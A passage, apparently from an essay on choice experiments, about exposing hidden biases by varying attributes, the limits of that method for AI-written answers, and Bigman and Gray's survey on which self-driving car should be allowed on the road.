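| quiet road | busy road | 96% | 40% | +56 |

Three new kinds of pair make the previously invisible bias show up as very large errors. The usual procedure then works, and adding busy roads to the model recovers both weights.

The same approach works for features of the survey. Bigman and Gray varied the answer format at random, so the difference between their two groups is strong evidence that the format affected the answers. Researchers could test the explanation for the gambling data by giving identical problems to laboratory and online participants, then varying the payment and the number of repetitions within each group.

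However, the researcher has to suspect an attribute before varying it, and the residuals may not show which attribute to suspect. People also draw conclusions from unusual combinations. If a flat is cheap, large and quiet, they may suspect that something is wrong with it, so their choices won't measure their attitude to rent alone. With AI-written answers, it is hard to change one attribute at a time, because making an answer more cautious, for example, usually makes it longer.

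Experiments on choices also can't show which preferences people would want someone to act on. Bigman and Gray asked 993 people which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of respondents. People may answer such questions with whatever sounds most respectable, but their answers can reveal a conflict between their choices and their principles that wouldn't appear in a list of prediction errors.
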